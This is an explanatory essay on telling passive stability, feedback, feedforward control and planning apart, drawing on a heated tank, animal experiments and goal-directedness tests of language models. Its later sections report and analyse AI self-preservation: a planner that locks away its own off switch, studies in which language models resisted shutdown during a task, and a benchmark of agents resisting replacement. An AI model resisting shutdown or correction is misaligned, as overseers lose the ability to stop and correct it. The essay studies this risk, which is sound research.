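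A shorter horizon reduces the computation, but the planner may predict a problem too late. A planner with a 15-minute horizon, set to use as little heat as possible, would start preheating only about 6 minutes before a 10-minute draught. That isn't enough preheating, so it would have to shut the hatch, which could have stayed open with an earlier start.

The calculation also takes time. If the planner needs 2 minutes to work out that it should start heating at once, the tank gets only 8 minutes of preheating and falls to −2.15. The planner can avoid this by planning actions that begin 2 minutes after the calculation starts, if the forecast comes early enough. A thermostat or a fixed feedforward rule can respond almost immediately.

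Planning also creates new ways for a system to fail. In *The ground of optimization*, for example, a robot helps a ball past obstacles in a valley. A change as small as a cut wire or one altered bit in the robot's memory can disable it or reverse its goal, so that it carries the ball to the highest point.

Disabling the robot may do little harm, because the ball can still roll down by itself if nothing blocks it. Reversing the robot's goal is worse than having no robot, and reversing the tank planner's goal is likewise worse than having no planner. If an error makes the planner aim for the lowest temperature, it will turn the heat down 10 minutes before a 10-minute draught and keep it down until the draught stops. The water will end up 10.6 degrees too cold, compared with 6.3 if the heater had stayed at its ordinary setting.

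## Telling the grades apart by experiment

A record of success does not show whether a system relies on passive stability, error-correcting feedback, feedforward control or model-based planning. Suppose a tank exchanges heat with its surroundings ten times as fast as the usual one, and its heater setting never changes. A 10-minute draught that cools the water by 1 degree per minute makes this tank 1 degree too cold. In the same draught, the tank controlled by the planner that needs two minutes to calculate becomes 2.15 degrees too cold.

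Of the two, the unregulated tank withstands draughts better. The robustness measure in *The ground of optimization*, which covers the kinds and sizes of disturbance a system can absorb, therefore cannot be used to tell which of the four grades a system belongs to.

### The response table

A machine could store the draught planner's answers for three forecasts: no preheating for a 5-minute draught, 10 minutes of preheating for a 10-minute draught, and a shut hatch for a 15-minute draught. By looking up the answer for each forecast, it would match the planner in all three cases without predicting anything. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point about intelligence in 1981 by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of limited length.

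An 8-minute draught would separate the two machines. The planner calculates that the water must start 1.7 degrees too warm, which takes about 4 minutes of preheating. The other machine's table has no entry for 8 minutes. If the machine estimates one from the entries for 5 and 10 minutes, it preheats for 6 minutes and wastes heat. But a defender of the table can add the missing entry, and another for any test that an investigator announces, so no finite list of tests can rule out a table large enough to cover them all.

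The objection is right about what behaviour can prove, but even this tank would need a very large table. If the forecast gives wind or calm for each of the next 20 minutes, there are about a million possible forecasts, and with ten heater strengths the table needs ten million entries. An investigator who picks a test after the table is finished can choose a case it lacks. The table protects the tank as well as the planner does against the threats it covers, so the difference matters only for threats that nobody listed.

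### Six interventions

An investigator can learn more by interfering with a system than by watching it. The table shows how a system of each pure grade should respond to six interventions. The planner in the table also measures the temperature and corrects its predictions.

| Intervention | Passive stability | Error-correcting feedback | Feedforward control | Model-based planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
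| Cut the power or the sensor | No change | Correction stops | Response to the warning stops | No action without power; without a sensor, predictions slowly drift |
| Hide the warning | No change | No change | No response | No preparation, but later correction |
| Give the warning without the threat | No response | No response | Full response | Preparation, which stops once measurements contradict the forecast |
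| Present an unfamiliar threat | Same restoring force as before | Correction after an error appears | No response without a familiar signal | Preparation, if the model and forecast cover the threat |
| Change what an action does | No action to change | Old correction continues | Old response continues | New choice once the model includes the change |
| Change what an outcome is worth | No change | No change unless someone resets the target | Old response continues | New choice once the scoring rule includes the change |

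A stuck sensor is often more revealing than a missing one. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to a 2025 book on AI risk, describes a thermostat whose thermometer sticks at 67 °F. The thermostat keeps the heater running and never reacts when the reading doesn't rise. In the tank, a thermometer stuck at 1 degree below the target makes a proportional heater with a gain of 0.9 warm the water to 9 degrees above the target. A planner could detect that the reading isn't rising as its model predicts, but only if its builder allowed for the thermometer being wrong.

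The last intervention needs care because a thermostat changes its behaviour at once when someone turns its dial. A better test changes the value of something that the system affects only indirectly. For example, if ventilation no longer matters, the draught planner can stop preheating before a 10-minute draught and shut the hatch instead. A feedforward rule for preheating would continue to preheat.

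For a clear result, the change must be new to the system, and the system must receive information about it. The investigator must also measure the system's first response, before it can learn from the results of its actions. A classic experiment on rats meets these conditions.

### Spoiling the reward

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food regardless of what they did. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned, and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, now without getting any food, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

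The result was the same whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session. Later tests confirmed that the aversions were about equally strong, so a weaker aversion in the control group does not explain the difference.

The test must leave out the food. Bouton (2021) explains in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that this prevents the rat from ever experiencing the spoiled food as a result of pressing. A rat that had only stored a tendency to press in that box would have no reason to press less. To press less, a rat has to combine the knowledge that pressing brings a certain food with the knowledge that the food is now unpleasant.

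More practice can remove this flexibility. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, describe a 1982 experiment by Adams in which rats learned to press a lever for food. Some made 100 rewarded presses and others made 500. After Adams devalued the food, only the 100-press rats pressed less. The others pressed as often as rats for which the food had kept its value. Watching the two groups press for food would not have shown this difference.

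The number of presses alone does not determine when an action becomes a habit. Bouton reports that in one procedure, habits can form after about 360 pairings of a press with food, while in another, rats were still sensitive to the food's value after about 1,054. In the second procedure, food was available only during a 30-second tone, and about half of the tones brought no food. When every tone brought food, rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing when the reward is predictable.

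Having a choice during training can also matter. Klossek and colleagues taught 42 children aged three to four to touch butterfly icons on a screen to play clips from two cartoons. They then showed the children the clips from one cartoon many times. Children who had trained with both icons on the screen then preferred the icon for the other cartoon. Those who had trained with one icon at a time showed no such preference, although they had seen similar numbers of clips.

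A failure to respond to devaluation is harder to interpret. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that rats were insensitive to devaluation after 2 or 8 training sessions, sensitive after 16, and insensitive again after 31. The early insensitivity appeared after too few sessions to be a habit produced by long practice.

An animal may also predict the outcome correctly without knowing that its value has changed. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. After a single pairing of the sugar water with illness, they reduced the second action but not the first. In another experiment, rats reduced the first action after tasting the sugar water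 again. They may have needed that taste to discover that they no longer liked it.

A drop in pressing is therefore good evidence that a predicted outcome guides the action, but the absence of a drop is only weak evidence against this. Even a drop shows only a very short plan, because the rat needs only to predict the result of one action and compare it with not acting.

### The two-step choice task

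Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a test in which the value of outcomes keeps changing. Seventeen people each completed about 200 trials. On each trial, they chose between two symbols, and their choice led to one of two coloured screens. Each symbol led to its usual screen 70% of the time and to the other screen 30%. They then chose between two further symbols, each with its own slowly changing chance of paying money.

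Suppose symbol A usually leads to pink and B to blue. A person chooses A, happens to reach blue, and wins a reward. A learner that only repeats rewarded choices becomes more likely to choose A again. A planner becomes more likely to choose B, because B usually leads to blue.

If the win raises the planner's estimate of the best chance on blue from 50% to 60%, while pink stays at 50%, the calculation is

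value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

Daw and colleagues found both patterns. People were more likely to repeat a first choice that had led to a win, but the effect depended on whether they had reached the screen by the common or the rare route. The simple effect of reward was clear in 14 of the 17 people, and the pattern expected from planning was positive in 10. In a model that mixed the two strategies, the median weights were 61% for learning from reward alone and 39% for planning.

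In brain scans, Daw and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum, a region associated with learning from reward, reflected both planning and the simpler strategy. They had expected it to reflect only the simpler one. Planning influenced this activity more in people whose choices depended more on planning. One person, and perhaps one brain signal, can therefore combine two of the grades.

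A person's winnings in this task would not have shown any of this. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations in which planning did not improve performance. Part of the reason is that the first choice has little effect. The chances of payment stay between 25% and 75%, so even the best first choice raises the chance of winning by at most 20 percentage points, and usually by much less.

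The response-table objection applies here too. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in 2015 that a learner can produce much the same pattern without planning, by tracking which screen has recently given rewards and learning which first choice goes with each case. A long experiment gives people time to learn this rule. Their choices in the first few trials, or just after an unannounced swap of the routes to pink and blue, would give stronger evidence of planning.

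### Beavers and a loudspeaker

From the 1960s onward, the ethologists Lars Wilsson and P. B. Richard tested what makes beavers build. When they played the sound of running water through a loudspeaker, beavers piled sticks and other material on or near it, even though there was no leak. A beaver that repairs its dam seems to foresee that a leak will drain its pond. *The Road to Wanting* speculates that a beaver may picture the effects of adding twigs in a particular place, but offers no experiment to support this.

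This is a warning without a threat. A fixed link from sound to building would produce this response, but a planner that took the sound as evidence of a leak would also start to build. The two explanations differ more in what should happen later, when the sound continues but the pond does not shrink. A planner with a good model of dams should then begin to doubt that there is a leak.

Other observations suggest that the beavers were not following a rule based on sound alone. They often took a long time to respond to the loudspeaker. They also eventually blocked pipes that carried water through a dam, even when the openings were so far upstream and so deep that they made no sound of running water. Hiding the sound therefore delayed the repair but did not prevent it. The beavers may have responded to the current or to the falling water level, which would make the behaviour partly feedback.

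Wilsson also found that young beavers raised in captivity could build dams without having learned from other beavers. This suggests that they inherit much of the behaviour, as bacteria inherit their responses to chemical cues. The evidence fits inherited responses to several signs of a leak, combined with correction if the water keeps falling. It does not show that beavers compare the consequences of different repairs. To test this, an experimenter would have to change what a repair does, for instance by making the usual place for sticks useless and a new place effective. The experimenter would then see where a beaver that had learned of the change builds first.

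### The wasp that inspects its nest again

A digger wasp brings a paralysed cricket to its burrow as food for its young, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection. The wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. According to *The Road to Wanting*, Fabre repeated this forty times.

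The story became a popular example of mindless behaviour, partly through an engineer's retelling. He left out another of Fabre's results, in which a wasp from a different colony of the same species stopped inspecting the burrow after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in.

If someone moves the cricket while the wasp inspects the burrow, leaving it at the entrance no longer ensures that it will be there afterwards. A wasp that follows the rule "cricket at the entrance, so inspect" will repeat the cycle as long as someone keeps moving the cricket. Some repetition could also be sensible, because a parasite might have entered the burrow or earth might have fallen in, but forty inspections in quick succession are harder to explain this way.

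The wasp that stopped did change its behaviour after its usual routine failed, which is evidence of learning, or at least of a more flexible rule, such as skipping a step it has just repeated several times. *The Road to Wanting* accepts that such a rule might explain the result. A planner that knew the cricket would move could skip the inspection on the first trial, whereas this wasp needed several failures.

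An experimenter could tell a plan from a rule about repetition by leaving the cricket in place and putting an obstacle in the burrow. A wasp that skips the inspection only because it has done it so often would drag the cricket into the obstacle. A wasp that takes the new danger into account would inspect again, provided it had some sign that the burrow had changed. The routine is more rigid in some wasps of this species than in others, but Fabre's observations do not show that any of them plan.

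### Would the system adapt if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses one of these interventions to define an agent formally, as a system that would adapt its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

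Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Because of ice, it moves in its chosen direction with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The chance of reaching the cheese by choosing right is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

Choosing left gives a chance of 0.3. If the experimenter changes q to 0.1, left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has learned about the change should switch to it. The mouse should also switch if the ice changes instead, so that p is 0.25. If both change, right is still the better choice, so the experimenter has to change one at a time to detect any adaptation.

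The method also identifies what the mouse is trying to get. If the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up, changes in the ice no longer affect its choice. The ice mattered only because it affected the chance of getting cheese, so cheese is the mouse's goal and not just a step toward something else. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such experiments can recover which parts of a system make decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve.

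A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaces its heater with a cooler, it still turns the device on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. But designers who knew about the cooler would have wired the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally would not adapt, because its parameters no longer change.

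A language model with fixed parameters can still change its answers when a user tells it that two actions have swapped effects. So whether a system adapts depends partly on whether it can receive information about the change.

A system can also adapt without planning. Ashby's homeostat changes its settings after someone reverses a connection, so it seems to meet the criterion, although it predicts nothing and has to fail before it changes. Kenton and colleagues allow the mouse to learn about a change through repeated trials, which includes this kind of learning. In her review of *The ground of optimization*, Vanessa Kosoy likewise argues that agency is optimization plus learning, because an agent can steer many possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. To identify planners, an investigator has to count how many times a system fails before it adapts, because a planner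 that receives accurate information about a change may not have to fail at all.

The criterion is still useful for AI safety because it can expose influence that a designer did not intend. Kenton and colleagues consider a recommendation system that aims to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its users. An earlier analysis had concluded that such a system has no incentive to change people's opinions. But if the model is built from past click data, a change in how recommendations shift opinions will change the model's predictions and therefore the system's recommendations. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system may be influencing its users' opinions in a goal-directed way.

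### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities to pursue a goal they have been given. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average of 15 cm, and the model's measuring ability should allow 18 cm. If it builds 17 cm, its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or two-thirds. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring ability allows.

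To estimate each model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of a task separately. They gave eight models from early 2025 or before, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three to five simulated blocks. In some tasks the models had to build a tall tower from two of the blocks, and in others they had to divide all the blocks between two towers of similar height. Each measurement of a block's height contained a random error, so an accurate estimate required several measurements. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, but then did not.

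Most of the models fell short of a full score. Their ranking was similar across tasks but differed from their ranking by performance. GPT-4o, for example, was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. Prompting a model to "really go for it" helped only partly. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, but the method can still separate effort from ability.

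A high score does not show that a model plans, because a fixed rule, such as measuring every block ten times and stacking the tallest two, could score well without comparing any alternatives. Everitt and colleagues measured only the pursuit of goals given in a prompt, not of any goals a model may have acquired in training.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the behaviour of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, and examined its internals. The model had to reach a goal square in a grid with walls. Its moves became less accurate in larger and more crowded grids. Reflecting or rotating the grid made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a preference for one direction.

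Arghal and colleagues then changed whether collecting a key was useful. When a locked door blocked the path, the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves went toward it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games. The model usually passed this test, but its errors resemble those of a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

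A model can also make a wrong move because it represents the grid incorrectly. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, and it identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It placed the model and the goal close to their true positions but often missed walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. A score based only on behaviour would count these moves as failures to pursue the goal.

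Another probe was used to look for plans in the model's activity. It predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time from activity recorded after the model had reasoned but before it moved, compared with 42% from activity recorded before the reasoning. Longer plans were much harder to recover. The best accuracy for the first five moves was 7%, still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

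These probes show that the activity contains information about the grid and upcoming moves, but not that the model uses this information to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues replaced the activity with activity from a grid in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. Replacing that much activity may amount to giving the model a different grid or a different answer. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, researchers could alter the planned route at particular squares, and the player would follow the new route.

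## What acting against a threat in advance requires

Bacteria that prepare for maltose, dogs that jump when a light goes out and a planner that preheats a tank all act before harm occurs. A general argument about what makes this possible has five steps:

1. To act against a threat in advance, a system needs a sign of the threat, enough lead time, a link from the sign to a suitable action, and the means to carry out that action.
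2. Design, evolution, learning or computation can supply the link.
3. A system that responds only to error has no early sign, so it cannot act in advance.
4. Feedforward control can act in advance against threats that recur.
5. Against an unfamiliar threat, a system needs a predictive model.

### Sign, lead time, link and means

Ashby collected cases in which a regulator fails to meet one of these requirements. Rain on a windscreen hides the signs that a driver needs, while a stuck rudder or a lost arm takes away the means to act. A regulator also needs enough different actions to match the situations it faces. A press photographer whose twenty subjects all differ in distance and brightness needs a camera with at least twenty settings to make every negative equally sharp and dense.

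A system also needs information about the present state, unless the same action suits every state. In Ashby's example, a railway signalman knows that fog has come, and his levers work, but he cannot tell where the trains in his section are. The tank's planner would have a similar problem without a thermometer. Before a 10-minute draught, a tank at its target temperature needs 10 minutes of full heating, one that is 2 degrees too warm needs about 5, and one that is 2 degrees too cold needs about 13.

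Lead time is sufficient if

lead time ≥ time to detect the sign + time to choose an action + time for the action to work

Because choosing takes time, a stored rule can succeed where a slow planner would start heating too late.

The possible sources of the link overlap. The Sokoban network, for example, learned through reward to compute its routes. People can also easily credit a system with work that its maker did. *The Road to Wanting* illustrates this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its engineers wanted to beat Garry Kasparov for fame and promotion, but the machine searched through the possible moves. Similarly, an engineer who connects a valve sensor to a heater predicts the effect of cold water once, and the heater then acts on every warning without predicting anything.

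Computation has an advantage over design, natural selection and past experience because it can produce a link after the sign has appeared.

### Feedback on an early proxy

Ashby's argument about imperfect regulation shows why a regulator starts late if it detects a disturbance only through the variable it protects. Feedback can avoid this delay by controlling a different variable. Suppose the pipe to the tank has its own thermometer and heater, which remove nine-tenths of any chill in the pipe. When someone opens the valve, this regulator corrects an error that already exists in the pipe. Even with no regulator of its own, the tank then settles 1 degree below its target instead of 10.

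The pipe's heater acts against the threat to the tank in advance, because it responds to the cold before the tank's temperature changes. It also uses ordinary feedback, but on a variable other than the tank's temperature, much as the fielder uses feedback on the image of the ball. Pain can work similarly when it makes someone pull a hand away from a stove before the burn is deep.

This arrangement works only because the pipe leads to the tank. The plumber knew this, but the regulator contains no representation of it. If cold air comes in through a window instead, the pipe stays warm and the tank cools without the regulator responding. The third step of the argument therefore holds only in a narrower form. A system cannot act in advance if its only information is the error in the variable that needs protection, unless the disturbance repeats and the system remembers earlier errors.

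One could also accurately describe a planner as a feedback device that corrects predicted errors. If its model predicts that the water will fall to −3.2 degrees when the limit is −2, the planner turns on the heater in response to the predicted gap of 1.2 degrees. A thermostat could not do the same, because the gap exists only in the model's output and a thermostat has no model to produce it.

### Threats that nobody has met before

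Feedforward control requires only that a suitable response exists before the threat arrives, so the fourth step overstates the need for recurrence. An engineer can connect the valve sensor to the heater before anyone has ever opened the valve, and the heater will then protect the tank the first time the valve opens.

A general response can also cover threats that played no part in its origin. A mouse that runs from anything large and fast will run from a robotic lawnmower, although none of its ancestors met one. It doesn't have to predict what the lawnmower would do, because the sign of danger and the remedy are both old. Whether a system needs a model depends on which part of the threat is new.

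| What is new | Example | What is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the threat | Cold water reaches the valve from a new reservoir | The stored response to an open valve |
| Size of the threat | An 8-minute draught, when the stored answers cover 5 and 10 minutes | A rule that estimates between stored answers, with some wasted heat |
| Sign of the threat | A written notice that someone will open the valve tomorrow | Something that connects the notice with cold water |
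| Action required | The heater has failed, and nobody has ever opened the hot-water valve | A prediction of what opening the valve would do, or a lucky guess |

A crude precaution can protect against even more threats. A controller that shuts the hatch whenever any sensor gives an unusual reading would keep out draughts, smoke and other things its designer never considered. Each false alarm would stop the ventilation, so the rule is useful only if these interruptions do little harm. Shutting the hatch would also make some threats worse, such as a gas leak indoors.

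The fifth step must therefore also be narrower. A system needs a predictive model if it has no suitable stored response and cannot risk learning from failure. Without one, it might still guess correctly, but not reliably.

The Road to Wanting explains the advantage of a model by comparing a driver who memorises instructions such as "sharp left at the gas station" with one who learns a street map. Fifty places have 2,450 trips between them, counting each direction separately. The first driver would have to memorise a route for every trip, while the second could work out any route from the map and find a detour if a road closed that morning. The theorem of Richens and colleagues suggests that a system able to handle enough different long tasks must contain something like this map, though it doesn't have to use the map to plan.

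### From thermostats to wanting

In *The Road to Wanting*, a supplement to their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a gradual progression from simple regulation to planning. They don't consider a rock rolling downhill "wantlike", but a rock that kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines would begin to qualify, as does a thermostat. A thermostat cannot predict consequences, search through possible actions or learn from what happens. Animals have more of these abilities, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution keeps producing such abilities because general strategies overcome more kinds of obstacle.

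They also argue that even a little planning is useful. A mouse's brain uses more energy than a spider's. They reason that if greater flexibility had brought no benefit until brains reached the human level, the mouse's brain would have stayed as small as the spider's. This shows that the mouse's larger brain must have been worth the extra energy, but the benefit could have come from sharper senses, better memory or finer control of movement instead of planning.

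Planning comes in degrees. The tank's planner, for example, could predict 1 minute ahead or 30, and compare two actions or a million. But a more sensitive or more powerful thermostat would be no closer to planning, because it would still compare no actions. A system can plan to a greater or lesser degree only if it has some way of predicting what its actions would do.

### Threats to the regulator itself

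A cold stream threatens the water in the tank, while a worker about to switch off the controller threatens the controller itself, and the water only as a consequence. Flint observed that systems with a separate steering part usually withstand threats to what they regulate much better than threats to the steering part.

In a comment on Flint's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that as AI systems become more general, people will use them for more economically valuable tasks, and the systems will withstand more kinds of disturbance, possibly including attempts to turn them off. The result could be an AI that steers strongly toward an outcome nobody wanted.

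Robustness to one disturbance does not guarantee robustness to another. A heater ten times as powerful can offset a stream ten times as cold, but a worker can switch it off just as easily. However, Shah's suggestion does not require foresight. A controller with a backup battery keeps running after someone cuts the mains, and programmers often set up a second program to restart the first whenever it stops. Neither arrangement predicts an attempt to switch the system off, but both make switching it off harder. Engineers who want an AI system to be reliable could therefore unintentionally make it hard to stop.

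Vanessa Kosoy, who regards agency as optimization plus learning, objected that Flint's definition leaves out learning. If the danger came from optimization alone, she wrote, the same category would include pandemics, runaway global warming and a hypothetical vacuum collapse triggered by a particle accelerator. These threats require very different solutions than AI does.

Learning does separate AI from these other dangers, as Kosoy says, but it does not fully explain how a system could protect itself in advance. A system cannot learn from its own permanent shutdown, so the experience has to come from other individuals or from training. Natural selection favours mice that escape cats, and a training process could reward networks that avoid shutdown. Fleeing protects a mouse even if it has no model of itself. But if a threat differs enough from anything in a system's history, the system has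 to work out that it is dangerous.

### What self-protection adds

Suppose a worker plans to switch off the tank's planner in 15 minutes, just as a 5-minute draught begins. The heater will then stay at its ordinary setting. The planner has forecasts of both events, and it can lock the cabinet that contains its switch. Its model includes a quantity a, which is 1 while the planner controls the heater and 0 after the worker switches it off:

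dx/dt = −0.1x + au + d

The limits on the heater and the water are the same as before, and the planner still shuts the hatch only as a last resort. Otherwise it uses as little extra heat as possible.

| Plan | Lowest value of x | Total extra heat |
|---|---|---|
| Make no preparation | −3.93 | 0 |
| Heat fully for just over 10 minutes before the switch-off | −2.00 | 5.1 degrees |
| Shut the hatch before the switch-off | 0 | 0 |
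| Lock the cabinet and heat fully during the draught | −1.97 | 2.5 degrees |

The planner locks the cabinet because a working controller is the best-scoring way to keep the water warm without shutting the hatch, even though the scoring rule gives no value to survival. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, the idea that many different goals make the same means useful, including staying in operation.

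This kind of self-protection requires four things beyond the ability to foresee the draught:

- A model that includes the system itself. Without a in its equation, the planner would expect to heat the tank throughout the draught. It would foresee the draught but not its own loss, and so would leave the cabinet unlocked.
- A long enough horizon. The draught takes 2.2 minutes to bring the water to its limit, so a planner that looked only 2 minutes ahead would never predict a problem while it was still running.
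- An available action. If the planner could not lock the cabinet, it would preheat the tank. This would protect the water but not the planner.
- A target that its loss would set back. If the draught lasted only 2 minutes, the water would fall to −1.8 with the planner switched off, so locking the cabinet would gain nothing.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes planning and a broad model of the world central to the danger. The systems that concern Carlsmith have three properties, including advanced capabilities and "agentic planning". Systems with advanced capabilities outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or hacking. Systems that engage in agentic planning use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The Go program AlphaGo plans in this sense, but thermostats, forest fires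 and balls rolling down hills do not.

The third property is "strategic awareness". The planner's model must represent the effects of gaining and keeping power well enough to predict, for example, what would happen if the planner tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo can foresee a threat to its position many moves ahead, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board and cannot represent a person about to unplug it.

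Carlsmith's requirements exclude systems that are hard to stop only because they have a backup battery or an automatic restart. Such systems can still do harm, but Carlsmith expects people to contain it more easily because the systems do not try to keep their power when someone tries to stop them.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. Such a system could have an accurate model of itself, a long planning horizon and many available actions, but shutdown would achieve its goal rather than hinder it. Soares and colleagues had earlier objected that such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down, a problem Goldstein considers less serious than it seems.

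### Why foresight need not lead to resistance

Even a planner that meets all four conditions may let the worker switch it off. In the tank example, locking the cabinet saves 2.6 degrees of heat compared with preheating. If the scoring rule penalizes interfering with the switch by more than this, the planner preheats instead. It may also preheat because it is unsure that the lock will work. If it relies on the lock and the worker has an even chance of opening the cabinet anyway, the water is as likely as not to fall to −3.93.

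In a later essay, Carlsmith writes that his earlier work left this part of the argument too vague. An agent's choice depends on how much it values the power it could gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do, how bad failure would be, and how good its best alternative is. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million, with a 50% chance of success. She would have to lie and then live under a false identity. The money gives her some reason to steal, but she may still prefer to keep her job.

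Carlsmith adds that these restraints matter less for an AI that could take over the world easily and in many ways. It would have little reason to fear failure, and if it disliked one method it could use another. Even a weak reason to seek power might then be enough.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to inferring that an agent is disposed to resist shutdown from the fact that self-preservation is useful to it. An agent may have several goals, and staying in operation may help one while conflicting with another, such as respecting people's preferences. We therefore need to know the agent's goals and how it weighs them before we can predict its behaviour.

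The philosopher Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it itself. He proves, under six assumptions, that the agent will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it interferes with the button.

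Thorstad argues that this assumption can fail once someone has asked the agent to shut down. An agent that respects people's wishes would mind ignoring the request. The request could also change the agent's forecast, because it is evidence that something bad may happen if the agent continues. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that would rather eat something unpleasant than leave it, but prefers to drop it when told to. A planner could honour a request for either reason, but whether it does depends on its values and beliefs, which foresight does not determine.

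Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) gave a mathematical reason to expect an agent to resist shutdown in situations that its training did not cover. Any goal that makes shutdown the best choice can be turned into one that favours staying on by swapping the value it assigns to being shut down with the value it assigns to another state that the agent can keep returning to. This holds if the agent cares enough about the distant future. With nine such states, at least nine goals favour staying on for every one that favours shutdown. If every goal that fits the training is equally likely, the agent will choose shutdown at most about one time in ten.

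Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. Under that assumption, an agent trained not to steal garden snakes might be just as likely to steal an albino snake as to leave it alone, because it had never encountered one. Thorstad is right that modern AI systems use similarities between old and new situations. This weakens the argument that they would resist shutdown, but does not show what a particular system has learned about shutdown.

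It is also possible to train an agent to have no preference about how long it runs. In experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), which Thorstad describes, agents collected coins on small grids and could press a button to make the game longer. The training rewarded them for making each available length equally likely and for collecting as many coins as possible within whatever length they got. The measure of neutrality was

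−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

where P(l) is the probability that the game has length l. With two possible lengths, it reaches its maximum of 1 when each has a 50% chance. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and coin collection within each length. They could use the available time well without a general tendency to extend it.

Thorstad objects that an agent with this neutrality does worse when more time would be useful. If a short game yields at most one coin and a long game yields 20, an agent that always extended the game would collect 20 coins, while a neutral agent would collect 10.5 on average. This loss is real, but the example also shows that an agent's ability to use its time can be trained separately from its disposition to gain more.

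### AI models that learned of a coming shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that continuing would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply lowered the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

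The models may have resisted shutdown because they were trying to finish their task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three models, even when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them. The models also complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems.

These results are evidence against a strong drive to survive, but instrumental convergence remains a concern. A system that resists shutdown to finish a task protects itself for the same kind of reason that the tank's planner locks the cabinet. Unlike the planner, the language models usually stopped when someone clearly gave shutdown priority.

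*SURVIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of situations. In 142 scenarios, a simulated person gave an AI agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, hand its work to a replacement or report its own mistake. Across fifteen models, agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. The count includes agents that only hesitated or protested, but in 70% of these cases the person did not get the outcome they needed. The scenarios deliberately combined several pressures toward self-preservation, so the rate does not estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use.

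The rates ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61%, while the company's more capable Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest. More capable models therefore do not always resist more.

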